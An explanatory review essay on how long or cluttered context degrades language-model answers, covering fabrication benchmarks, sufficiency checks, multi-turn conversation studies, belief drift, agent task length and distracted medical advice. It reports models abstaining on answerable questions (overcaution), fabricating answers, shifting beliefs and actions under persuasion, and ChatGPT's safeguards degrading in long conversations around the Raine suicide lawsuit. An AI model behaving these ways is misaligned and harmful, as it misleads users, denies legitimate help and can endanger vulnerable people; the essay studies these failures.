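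Roig claims that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This is true of the 11 models tested at that length, but only one of them, Qwen3 Next, had been below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and its rate rose by just over two points. The other four models below 10% at 128,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, weren't tested at 200,000 because they didn't support inputs that long. GLM 4.6 is better evidence that length matters, because its rate rose from 7% to 70%.

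The absence of a fact is likely to be harder to recognise in a long input, because a reader has to check the whole input to establish it, whereas a reader looking for a fact that is there can stop on finding it. But the longer inputs also contained more documents of the same kind. In Roig's first study, the shortest collection had 10 leases and the longest had 60, so a system asked about a nonexistent tenant had six times as many real leases to confuse with the missing one. Unlike the experiments with blank or masked filler, this design can't separate the effect of length from the effect of near matches.

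### Finding facts and resisting invention

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of the questions answerable from a single document, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. But when the documents did not contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air made one up 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. A company that tested only whether models could find facts would have rated the two about equal.

A model can be good at finding facts and still fabricate answers, because it can find facts by looking for the closest match to the question. If it always returns that match, it will do very well when the answer is present and fail whenever it isn't. A model that replied "unknown" to every question would never fabricate, but it would be useless. A fabrication rate therefore means little without the model's score for finding facts.

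All seven models that fabricated answers on fewer than 10% of probes also answered more than 91% of the single-document questions correctly. But many other models that were good at finding facts still fabricated answers often.

Roig thinks developers train resistance to fabrication separately, and argues that a model's family predicts this resistance better than its size does. The Llama 3.1 results give some support, since the 70B model fabricated more than the 8B one. But fabrication rates among the Qwen3 models ranged from 7% to 57%, which seems inconsistent with a strong family effect, and the study didn't cover how the models were trained.

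### Real transcripts and commercial models

Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an interest in how seriously they take this problem. The study's scoring leaves little room for that interest to affect the numbers. A bigger limitation is that the documents are tidy, synthetic and all in English. In the first paper, Roig claims only that a system unable to extract facts from documents like these will also fail on real ones, which leaves open how well a system that passes would do on real documents. The study also includes no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

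*HALC-Bench*, a test by Dilmegani that the analyst site AIMultiple updated in August 2026, does include closed models. It places real transcripts of company earnings calls within inputs of up to a million tokens. Each of its 204 questions includes a claim about a figure that the transcript never mentions, such as a specific tonnage of carbon emissions for the software company DocuSign. The only correct answer is "not mentioned", but other transcripts in the input often give similar figures for other companies.

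GPT-5.5 got 98.1% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 33.3%. Chroma had found that Claude models were the most likely to abstain when the input contained distractors, so a model family's caution on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it used software tools to search the text as a file instead of reading it all, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

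These scores need careful interpretation because a model could get full marks by answering "not mentioned" to all 204 questions. The test also counts a plain "no" as a fabrication, on the grounds that it implies the transcript gives a different figure, but some models may have meant only to reject the claim. Each model read inputs of only one size, so the results don't show whether length made any difference. They do show that fabrication at long lengths isn't confined to open-weight models.

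### Sufficient context

The tenant's question has a definite answer that everyone can recognise once the right lease turns up. Most systems have to judge whether the text is good enough without having the answer to check against. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this judgement a precise form. For a question Q and a supplied text C:

A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if Q has a plausible answer given the information in C.

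A text can be relevant without being sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition also doesn't require A′ to be true, so a text containing a wrong answer can be sufficient. Joren and colleagues wanted a test that works while a system is running, when nobody knows the true answer.

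Researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, recording whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer each question, and had models do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched the labels 81% of the time, but a live system couldn't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer. The researchers then used Gemini to sort the questions in standard tests. In one set, whose questions need two to four linked facts, Gemini classified the supplied text as insufficient for 55.4% of questions.

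Models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is what retrieval is meant to achieve, since the text contained answers to some of those questions. But when the text was insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several linked facts.

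*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a more direct comparison from a 2025 report, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, though the questions with insufficient text may have been harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all makes a model more confident. If so, the effect resembles the one on Oskamp's judges, whose confidence grew with every instalment they read.

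Models that search the web have the same weakness. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes daily tests in February 2026 of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other closed models on questions drawn from BBC news reports. Retrieving a page that lacked the necessary facts made a wrong answer more likely.

### Checking before answering

Letting the model answer only when the text passes a sufficiency check would also block correct answers. In the *Sufficient Context* study, models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had already learned the answer in training, or the text supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest.

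In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 have insufficient text. The model answers 16 of those 40 correctly, answers 16 incorrectly and abstains on eight. A perfect check for sufficient text would stop all 16 wrong answers but also withhold all 16 right ones. A check as accurate as Gemini was on the 115 examples would also block about four of the 60 questions that have sufficient text.

Whether an answer comes from the supplied documents matters more for some questions than for others. If someone asks which of two bands has more members, a correct answer from the model's memory is as good as one from a document. But the model can't know the notice period in a private lease unless a document states it. A guess of 90 days might be right, but the tenant couldn't rely on it. Roig's tenants are an extreme case because they are invented, so there is no right answer for the model to withhold.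 A strict check therefore suits private records much better than general knowledge.

Joren and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a small model classifies the text as sufficient or insufficient, and the main model estimates the probability that its own answer is right. A simple statistical formula combines these into a score, and the system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. A hospital could set the threshold high and accept more abstentions than a trivia app would. Among the questions the models answered, the method raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%, but it did not help the small model Gemma on the hardest set of questions.

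Training a model to recognise insufficient text is hard. Pairing questions with random passages is an easy way to make examples, but *GRACE* (2026) warns that a model can then succeed by noticing superficial differences. It would learn to reject an unrelated document, such as the boiler manual, but still accept a similar one that lacks the answer, such as the neighbour's lease. *GRACE* instead takes the passages that a search returned and removes the ones that support the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* warns that rewarding a model for correct answers and well-judged abstentions can teach it which facts it already knows, without teaching it to examine the passages.

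Fact-checking systems also do badly when the evidence is missing or contradictory. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in a recent contest scored above 0.1 on such claims.

Models can also abstain on questions they have enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of such questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 21.3%. Claude was also good at abstaining when evidence was missing, while the researchers attributed the smaller Llama model's rate to weak reasoning. A user who is told "the document doesn't say" can't easily tell whether that is true, and may have to read the document to find out.

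A simpler option is to tell the model to abstain when the evidence doesn't support an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this on small models, using 1,000 questions with five passages each. To create misleading evidence, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* found something similar.

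It is a harsh test because the altered passage may look normal. If someone changes 90 days to 30 in the lease for 14 Mill Lane, the text still contains a plausible answer to the tenant's question. That makes it sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. It would therefore pass even a perfect sufficiency check, and the model would tell the tenant 30 days.

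## Conversations that run long

In a long conversation, the model has written much of the context itself. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the whole exchange so far, including its own earlier replies. If one of those replies contained a wrong guess, that guess is now part of the context for the next answer.

People rarely explain everything at the start. They make a rough request, look at the reply and add details. Each new detail should make the next answer better.

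### One instruction in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits standard test questions into pieces that together hold the same information. One question asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

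A second language model played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message and chose whichever fitted the conversation best, so an assistant that asked a good question could get the relevant piece in reply. The researchers ran 15 models on about 600 instructions, ten times each. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

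| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction cut scores by an average of 39% of their starting value. The paper's introduction mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of only 28%, but the full results support the larger figure. Models given the list kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since most tasks fit within 8,000 tokens and all within 20,000, according to the final version of the paper (2026).

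The scoring favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after every message and the researchers counted its best attempt. But few real users reveal a request in such small pieces. To check whether this mattered, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and two were enough to cause a large drop in scores. All 31 instructions were complicated, though, and splitting a simple request across two messages may cause a smaller drop.

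### Lost ability and lost consistency

Each model tried each instruction ten times, so the researchers could compare its good attempts with its bad ones. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24.

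These measures make the loss of ability look small. On four of the six tasks, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. A model that goes from ten right answers in ten attempts to five still has an aptitude of 100, so the whole decline counts as unreliability. Still, the split shows that a model often fails on one attempt and succeeds on another with the same information, so trying again may work.

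Laban and colleagues trace the failures to early guesses. The models tended to offer a complete solution before they had all the requirements, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then patch that solution instead of starting over. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their replies were 33% longer and left room for more assumptions. Unreliability was still about 30 points when the randomness in the models' output was reduced to the minimum. Warning the models that the request would arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%.

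### Newer models

The drop is now smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found a drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The newer drop seems to be measured against results with the list of pieces instead of the original instruction, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable.

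Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. In conversation, average scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest when it got complete instructions in a single message, but its score fell more than Luna's.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger fall for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5%, even though it presented the pieces in a logical order. It left out the caption and summary tasks, which may account for part of the difference, since Li and colleagues had found the summaries the most stable of the six tasks.

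Results outside this benchmark are mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions to doctors, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. The follow-ups may have been harder, a problem that splitting a fixed instruction avoids. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) added retrieval, which improved the answers, but every retrieval method still did worse when the question came in pieces, partly because a fragment of a question finds different documents than the whole question does. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was nearly stable as the conversation changed, while the open models got much worse. GPT-5's stability doesn't contradict the other results, because using earlier evidence is a different skill from assembling a request out of fragments.

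### Removing the model's own replies

Laban and colleagues inferred from transcripts that models build on their own mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this by editing finished conversations. They kept every user message, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again.

On the right-or-wrong tasks, deleting the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average gain over all six tasks was only 2.7 points, while splitting had caused losses of 14 to 22 points, so the early guesses do harm but can't explain all of the loss. Calls to software tools improved by 22.3 points, but code got worse by 13.3, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful drafts.

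Blanking the replies helped even when the conversation stayed the same length. In a smaller comparison, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each blanked reply had as many words as the original, and the gain was almost the same, 6.8 points against 6.9. Luck is a more serious concern, because rerunning a conversation can change the result even without edits. To check this, the researchers also reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's failed conversations with the replies intact. The edited versions scored 36 points higher.

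They also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of the conversations, at least one of these removals improved the score, though most removals made no difference. The harmful reply was about as likely to be far from the end as close to it, so a system can't solve the problem by deleting the oldest replies.

Liu and colleagues dispute the diagnosis, arguing that guessing is a reasonable response to a vague request because training rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model can easily treat the next fragment as approval. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, because a real user told "three hours" might well say that sounds too short.

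They are much less convincing when they claim that bigger models and better training can't close the gap because the necessary information is missing. By the last message the conversation contains every piece, and models do nearly as well with those pieces in a list as with the original instruction. In Majumdar's terms, the ceiling is as high as it was. Training also helps a great deal. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught models to answer split instructions by using each model's own answers to the complete versions. Small open models trained this way reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

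### Changed answers to moral and political questions

A long context can also change a model's answers to questions that have no agreed answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. The researchers call the chosen statement a stated belief. They also set tasks in which an action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant, which implies support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

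| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debating another model | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Hearing factual arguments from another model | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading long texts | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Doing its own research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The debates and arguments covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests. The researchers picked requests that one model accepted and another refused, so the high percentages apply to questions on which models already disagreed. Some of GPT-5's changes may have made it more cautious, because Claude often refused the risky requests and argued that they were harmful.

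The researchers gave models texts of up to 80,000 words to read and tested whether their answers to 51 political survey questions changed. The answers moved towards the politics of the texts. Grok 4 changed the most, on 27.2% of questions. GPT-5 changed on 13.5%, and random variation probably explains little of this, since its answers to the same questions changed only 1.7% of the time after it did research, which left much less text in its context.

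Changing an answer can be reasonable, since Good's ideal reasoner also changes its mind when it reads relevant evidence. But the shifts mostly persisted when Geng and colleagues deleted up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. On a small set of questions, Grok 4's answers had shifted 90% of the time after it read conservative texts, and they still shifted at least 83% of the time with those sentences removed. The general slant of a text may therefore matter more than its arguments about the question, although the remaining sentences could have contained indirect arguments that the deletion missed.

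When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed within the first few exchanges, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. A developer who checked only what an agent said about an issue could miss a later change in what it did.

### Safeguards and the Raine case

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly directs someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

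OpenAI made the statement as Matt and Maria Raine sued the company. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. His parents allege that OpenAI is responsible for his death. The company's statement describes a general weakness in its product and doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

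The statement also doesn't identify the mechanism. A long conversation about suicide contains more text than a short one, but the user may also have repeated a request many times, reworded it or argued against a refusal. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that argument alone can change a model's position within ten exchanges.

OpenAI has since changed its systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI found an updated GPT-5 over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. That figure comes from the company's own evaluation of hard cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually.

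In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits over such harms against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one about the death of a 15-year-old. These suits are separate from the Raines' case.

### Many steps or many tokens

An agent can produce a long context without any user adding to it, because every action and its result go into the record. More steps therefore mean more tokens, and it is hard to tell which does the damage. Steps alone could do a lot. If an agent gets each step right with probability r and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is

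r^H

With r at 0.95, an agent completes 16 steps 44% of the time. With r at 0.99, it completes them 85% of the time.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks of different lengths. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain, inspecting each point to learn where the next one was. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded over four steps but only 7% of the time over 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps and 13% over 16. If every step were equally reliable, Qwen should have completed 16 steps about 76% of the time (87% of 87%). The fall is too steep for compounding alone to explain, even allowing for what appear to be only about 15 runs per result, so the later steps must have been less reliable than the earlier ones.

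To find out why, Mittal used three other tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances. In the ordinary version, the agent received one instruction at a time and saw the whole history. A second version kept the same steps but showed the agent only the current state and recent messages, and success fell faster with task length than in the ordinary version. A third version gave all the instructions in one message, and success started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline.

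The shortened history is poor evidence for this because it removed the agent's earlier work along with the tokens. Anchan and Sen got the opposite result when a fresh copy of their model took over every few transactions with a short note. Whether cutting the history helps probably depends on what remains. The third version is better evidence because it shows that the decline can happen without a back-and-forth exchange.

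A cleaner test would keep the steps fixed and add neutral text. The experiments with blank filler did something close to this, and accuracy fell, at least in small models, so both causes seem to be real. In ordinary conversations of a few thousand tokens, the content of earlier messages probably matters more than their length, as the "Acknowledged" experiment suggests. Mittal's models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so their collapse within 16 steps is a poor guide to how far current agents can get.

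### Starting again from a summary

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model collect their requirements into one instruction, and then to paste it into a new conversation. In their tests on four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the instruction one piece at a time. A final message that repeated all the pieces and told the model its earlier answers were wrong raised the average to 76.6. With the same pieces at the start of a new conversation, the model averaged 90.9, so leaving the old exchange in the context lowered the average by about 14 points.

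That list was complete and accurate because the researchers had prepared it. Liu and colleagues tested model-written summaries, using GPT-4o-mini. They also tried Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Code | Database | Software tools | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 74.2 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
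| The split conversation | 51.4 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| A plain summary | 57.1 | 44.9 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 52.8 | 56.9 | 49.4 | 66.9 | 56.5 |
| A rewritten, complete instruction | 66.9 | 65.3 | 85.7 | 77.7 | 73.9 |

The plain summary barely raised the average score, and it lowered the scores on database queries and maths. Rewriting the conversation as a single request recovered 20 points. A model did the rewriting, following rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the original instructions. One rule was to use only facts from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. A plain summary might include the assistant's wrong guess that Jay needs three hours, and in a new conversation that guess would look like something the user had said. The rules came from the same benchmark and the same kind of simulated user as the test,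 so they may work less well for real people.

Ignoring every reply can also make results worse. If a user writes "keep the second version but rename the function", the model can't do it without seeing the second version. This may be why results on code got worse when Li and colleagues blanked the replies. A good restart has to keep the work the user accepted and drop the guesses they didn't, but a model that could reliably tell these apart might not have got lost to begin with.

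Restarting a conversation could be dangerous for someone in distress. It might restore safeguards that had weakened over a long exchange, but it would also remove the earlier messages that showed the person was at risk. OpenAI's 2026 updates depend on noticing cues that build up over time, so if a summary carried into the new conversation left those cues out, the conversation would look harmless.

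## Irrelevant details in a patient's message

Extra material can mislead a model even in a short message. People who write to a doctor or a chatbot about a symptom may also mention their job, make a joke, apologise for worrying or mistype a few words. Most of this shouldn't affect the advice. People making judgements give relevant details less weight when irrelevant ones are present, and researchers can test models for a similar weakness by changing only the irrelevant details and checking whether the advice changes.

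### The same symptoms in different words

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, ran this test on synthetic messages from cancer patients and real posts from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions. They left out conditions specific to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, and made nine altered versions of each message. A small language model produced four of these by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or rewriting the message in an uncertain or a "colourful" (more dramatic) tone. Simple editing rules produced the other five.

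Four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, answered every version three times. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they asked about the original message again. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for one piece of advice, whether to manage the problem at home.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
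|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so its values can be higher than those in the previous column. The researchers report overall averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points, but the simple averages of these rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

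The colourful tone had the largest effect, but the capitals are better evidence that irrelevant details change the advice. A model that rewrites a message in a colourful tone might accidentally make a symptom sound milder or worse. Putting the message in capitals keeps the wording the same, and the advice still changed.

The last two columns count changes in only one direction, so these figures don't show that odd writing leads to less care overall. The researchers found that total accuracy stayed about the same, so other changes must have corrected roughly as many mistakes as were introduced, but a patient could still be wrongly told to stay at home.

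The models' advice was worse for women than for men. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Under most alterations, they were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. The researchers meant the alterations to imitate messages from people with limited English, health anxiety or little experience with computers, but they didn't collect messages from these groups, so the effect on them is inferred.

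The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 written cases. Seven of the alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when models read the case and 7.6 points when they questioned a simulated patient, so conversation neither reduced the problem nor made it noticeably worse.

### Jokes, pets and other people's illnesses

A patient's remark can also contain a medical term that has nothing to do with the illness. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, MedDistractQA, that adds one such sentence to questions from a US medical licensing exam. Some sentences used a medical term in a joke or figure of speech, and others described the health of someone other than the patient. GPT-4o wrote all the added sentences, using terms from the wrong answers.

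In one question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model must identify the type of virus responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o cited the joke as a crucial hint and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, even though, according to its own explanation, the virus it was considering doesn't usually cause urinary infections.

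The jokes lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points, depending on the model, and the remarks about other people lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9. General open models lost about 11 points on average and commercial ones about 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the least affected. Neither extra training on medical text nor telling models to ignore irrelevant information reliably helped. Even adding relevant passages from a standard medical textbook lowered most models' scores, by as much as 10.3 points.

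GPT-4o's mistake is a little more understandable in an exam, because exam writers rarely include a sentence for no reason. But patients talking about their lives don't choose every sentence for its diagnostic value.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by selecting sentences for their power to mislead. For each question, a model wrote eight sentences per wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that misled it most. Nine open models lost 19–32 points. Because the sentences were selected this way, the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary remarks cause mistakes. But one example shows why a model's explanation is poor evidence that it has ignored a detail. The correct answer was "smudge cells", a type of damaged blood cell, and the added sentence mentioned that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot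 a red herring, then used it as a clue and answered "teardrop cells".

### Why a fixed filter fails

One response would be to delete details of this kind before the model sees them. But relevance depends on the rest of the case. Let Y be the right answer, C the rest of the case and D the detail. The detail is irrelevant when

P(Y | C, D) = P(Y | C)

This means learning D doesn't change the probability of any possible answer. Since the condition also involves C and Y, the same detail can meet it in one case and fail it in another. Knowing about the aunt's parrot doesn't help a doctor answer a question about blood cells, but if a patient with pneumonia keeps a parrot, the doctor should consider psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds.

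In another MedDistractQA question, a man arrives at an emergency department sleepy, unsteady and slurring his words, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed low blood sugar, citing the candy. Removing the aunt's remark would clearly help, because it is a false clue and contains no information about the patient.

A filter that removed every remark about other people would do harm in other cases. Suppose a man with diabetes writes that his blood sugar has been rising and that his daughter, who cooks for him, has been ill. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* uses a sick caretaker as an example of something clinicians need to discover and connect to rising blood sugar. Overlooking such facts can lead to what researchers call a contextual error. If the filter deletes the daughter's illness,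 the assistant may suggest asking about a higher dose of medicine when the man needs help with meals. The higher dose could push his blood sugar too low once his daughter recovers.

Hong and colleagues tested a fixed filter in four models. They switched off the attention heads, the units that each carry out attention separately, that seemed responsible for distraction. This raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong answer, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the right one. The models now avoided whatever answer the sentence suggested, rather than ignoring the sentence. Blocking attention to that one sentence worked much better. Accuracy was about 65% in both situations, close to what the models achieved when the sentence was absent.

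It is hard to know which sentence to block. The researchers' method, EXCISE, blocks each sentence in turn to find the one that most influences the answer. It keeps that sentence blocked only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with the rest of the case. EXCISE raised accuracy by 16.7–22.8 points on the misleading questions and lowered it by 1.5–2.1 points on the original questions. It could still fail on an unusual but decisive fact, such as the parrot in the pneumonia case, which may also seem out of place.

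Social details raise the same problem. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. They found that background alone could change the recommended treatment. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (2025), Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz tested six leading models of late 2025 on a patient who had collapsed three times, shaking and unconscious, and whose brain scan and EEG were normal. One version described the patient as a male banker from Texas, and the other as an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The models gave the expected diagnosis, epilepsy, in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of answers about the woman.

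Telling the models to think about the case without the irrelevant facts raised these figures to 68% and 42%. On the woman's case, Gemini 3 Pro went from 0% to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 0%. The study used only one diagnostic case and one treatment case, with ten answers per version from each model. It also changed the patient's sex, origin and appearance together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

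The instruction leaves the model to decide which facts are irrelevant, which can be difficult. Coming from Mexico can matter when someone has seizures, because tapeworm cysts in the brain are a common cause of epilepsy in Latin America. A normal MRI makes cysts much less likely, so the woman's origin is less relevant after the scan. Some facts affect the advice but not the diagnosis. A lorry driver who has had a seizure needs different advice about work from a banker who has had one, and someone without a fridge needs a different plan for storing insulin.

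### Doctors are distracted too

Doctors also make these mistakes, so it is fair to compare models with them. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested ChatGPT on cases from five earlier experiments on 265 junior doctors. In three of the experiments, some versions of the cases contained a misleading finding or described a rude or distrustful patient. These versions lowered the doctors' accuracy by an average of 12 points, GPT-4's by 21 and GPT-3.5's by 9. The differences between ChatGPT and the doctors weren't statistically significant. In the other two experiments, the doctors first assessed a similar-looking case or read about a similar disease. This lowered their accuracy by 15 points but had no effect on ChatGPT's.

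Some of the misleading findings were real evidence, which makes them much harder to ignore than a parrot's feathers. One patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. These facts make an ulcer more likely, so a good diagnostician should consider one before the other findings rule it out.

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading findings at the start of a case also cut medical students' accuracy, from 27% to 11%. The students spent less time per word on these cases, which suggests that they settled on an answer too early. However, they had been told to work quickly, which may have made the effect larger.

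In the best direct comparison, changes in wording affected doctors less than AI models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave original and altered messages to ten physicians and five models, and used the physicians' majority view of each original as the correct answer. On the originals, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.9, while the physicians' recommendations changed less.

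The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points. The physicians' average rose by 0.8 points, but this means little because the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians were stable. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The earlier study had emphasised missed care, so the advice seems to be unstable in both directions.

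Doctors may be swayed by different things than AI models are. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Gender and tone affected the models more than the students, but the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read AI-written summaries or conversations instead of the original case. This could be a problem in hospitals that rely on doctors to catch AI mistakes but give them AI-written summaries.

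### Ignore, ask or refer

An assistant can decide what to do with a personal detail by considering whether the advice would change if the detail were different. Capital letters are never a reason to change the advice, so the assistant should ignore them. The daughter's illness might be, and one question about the man's meals would show whether it is. When the answer depends on an examination, or when waiting could be dangerous, the assistant should refer the person to a clinician. It shouldn't delay emergency advice to ask more questions.

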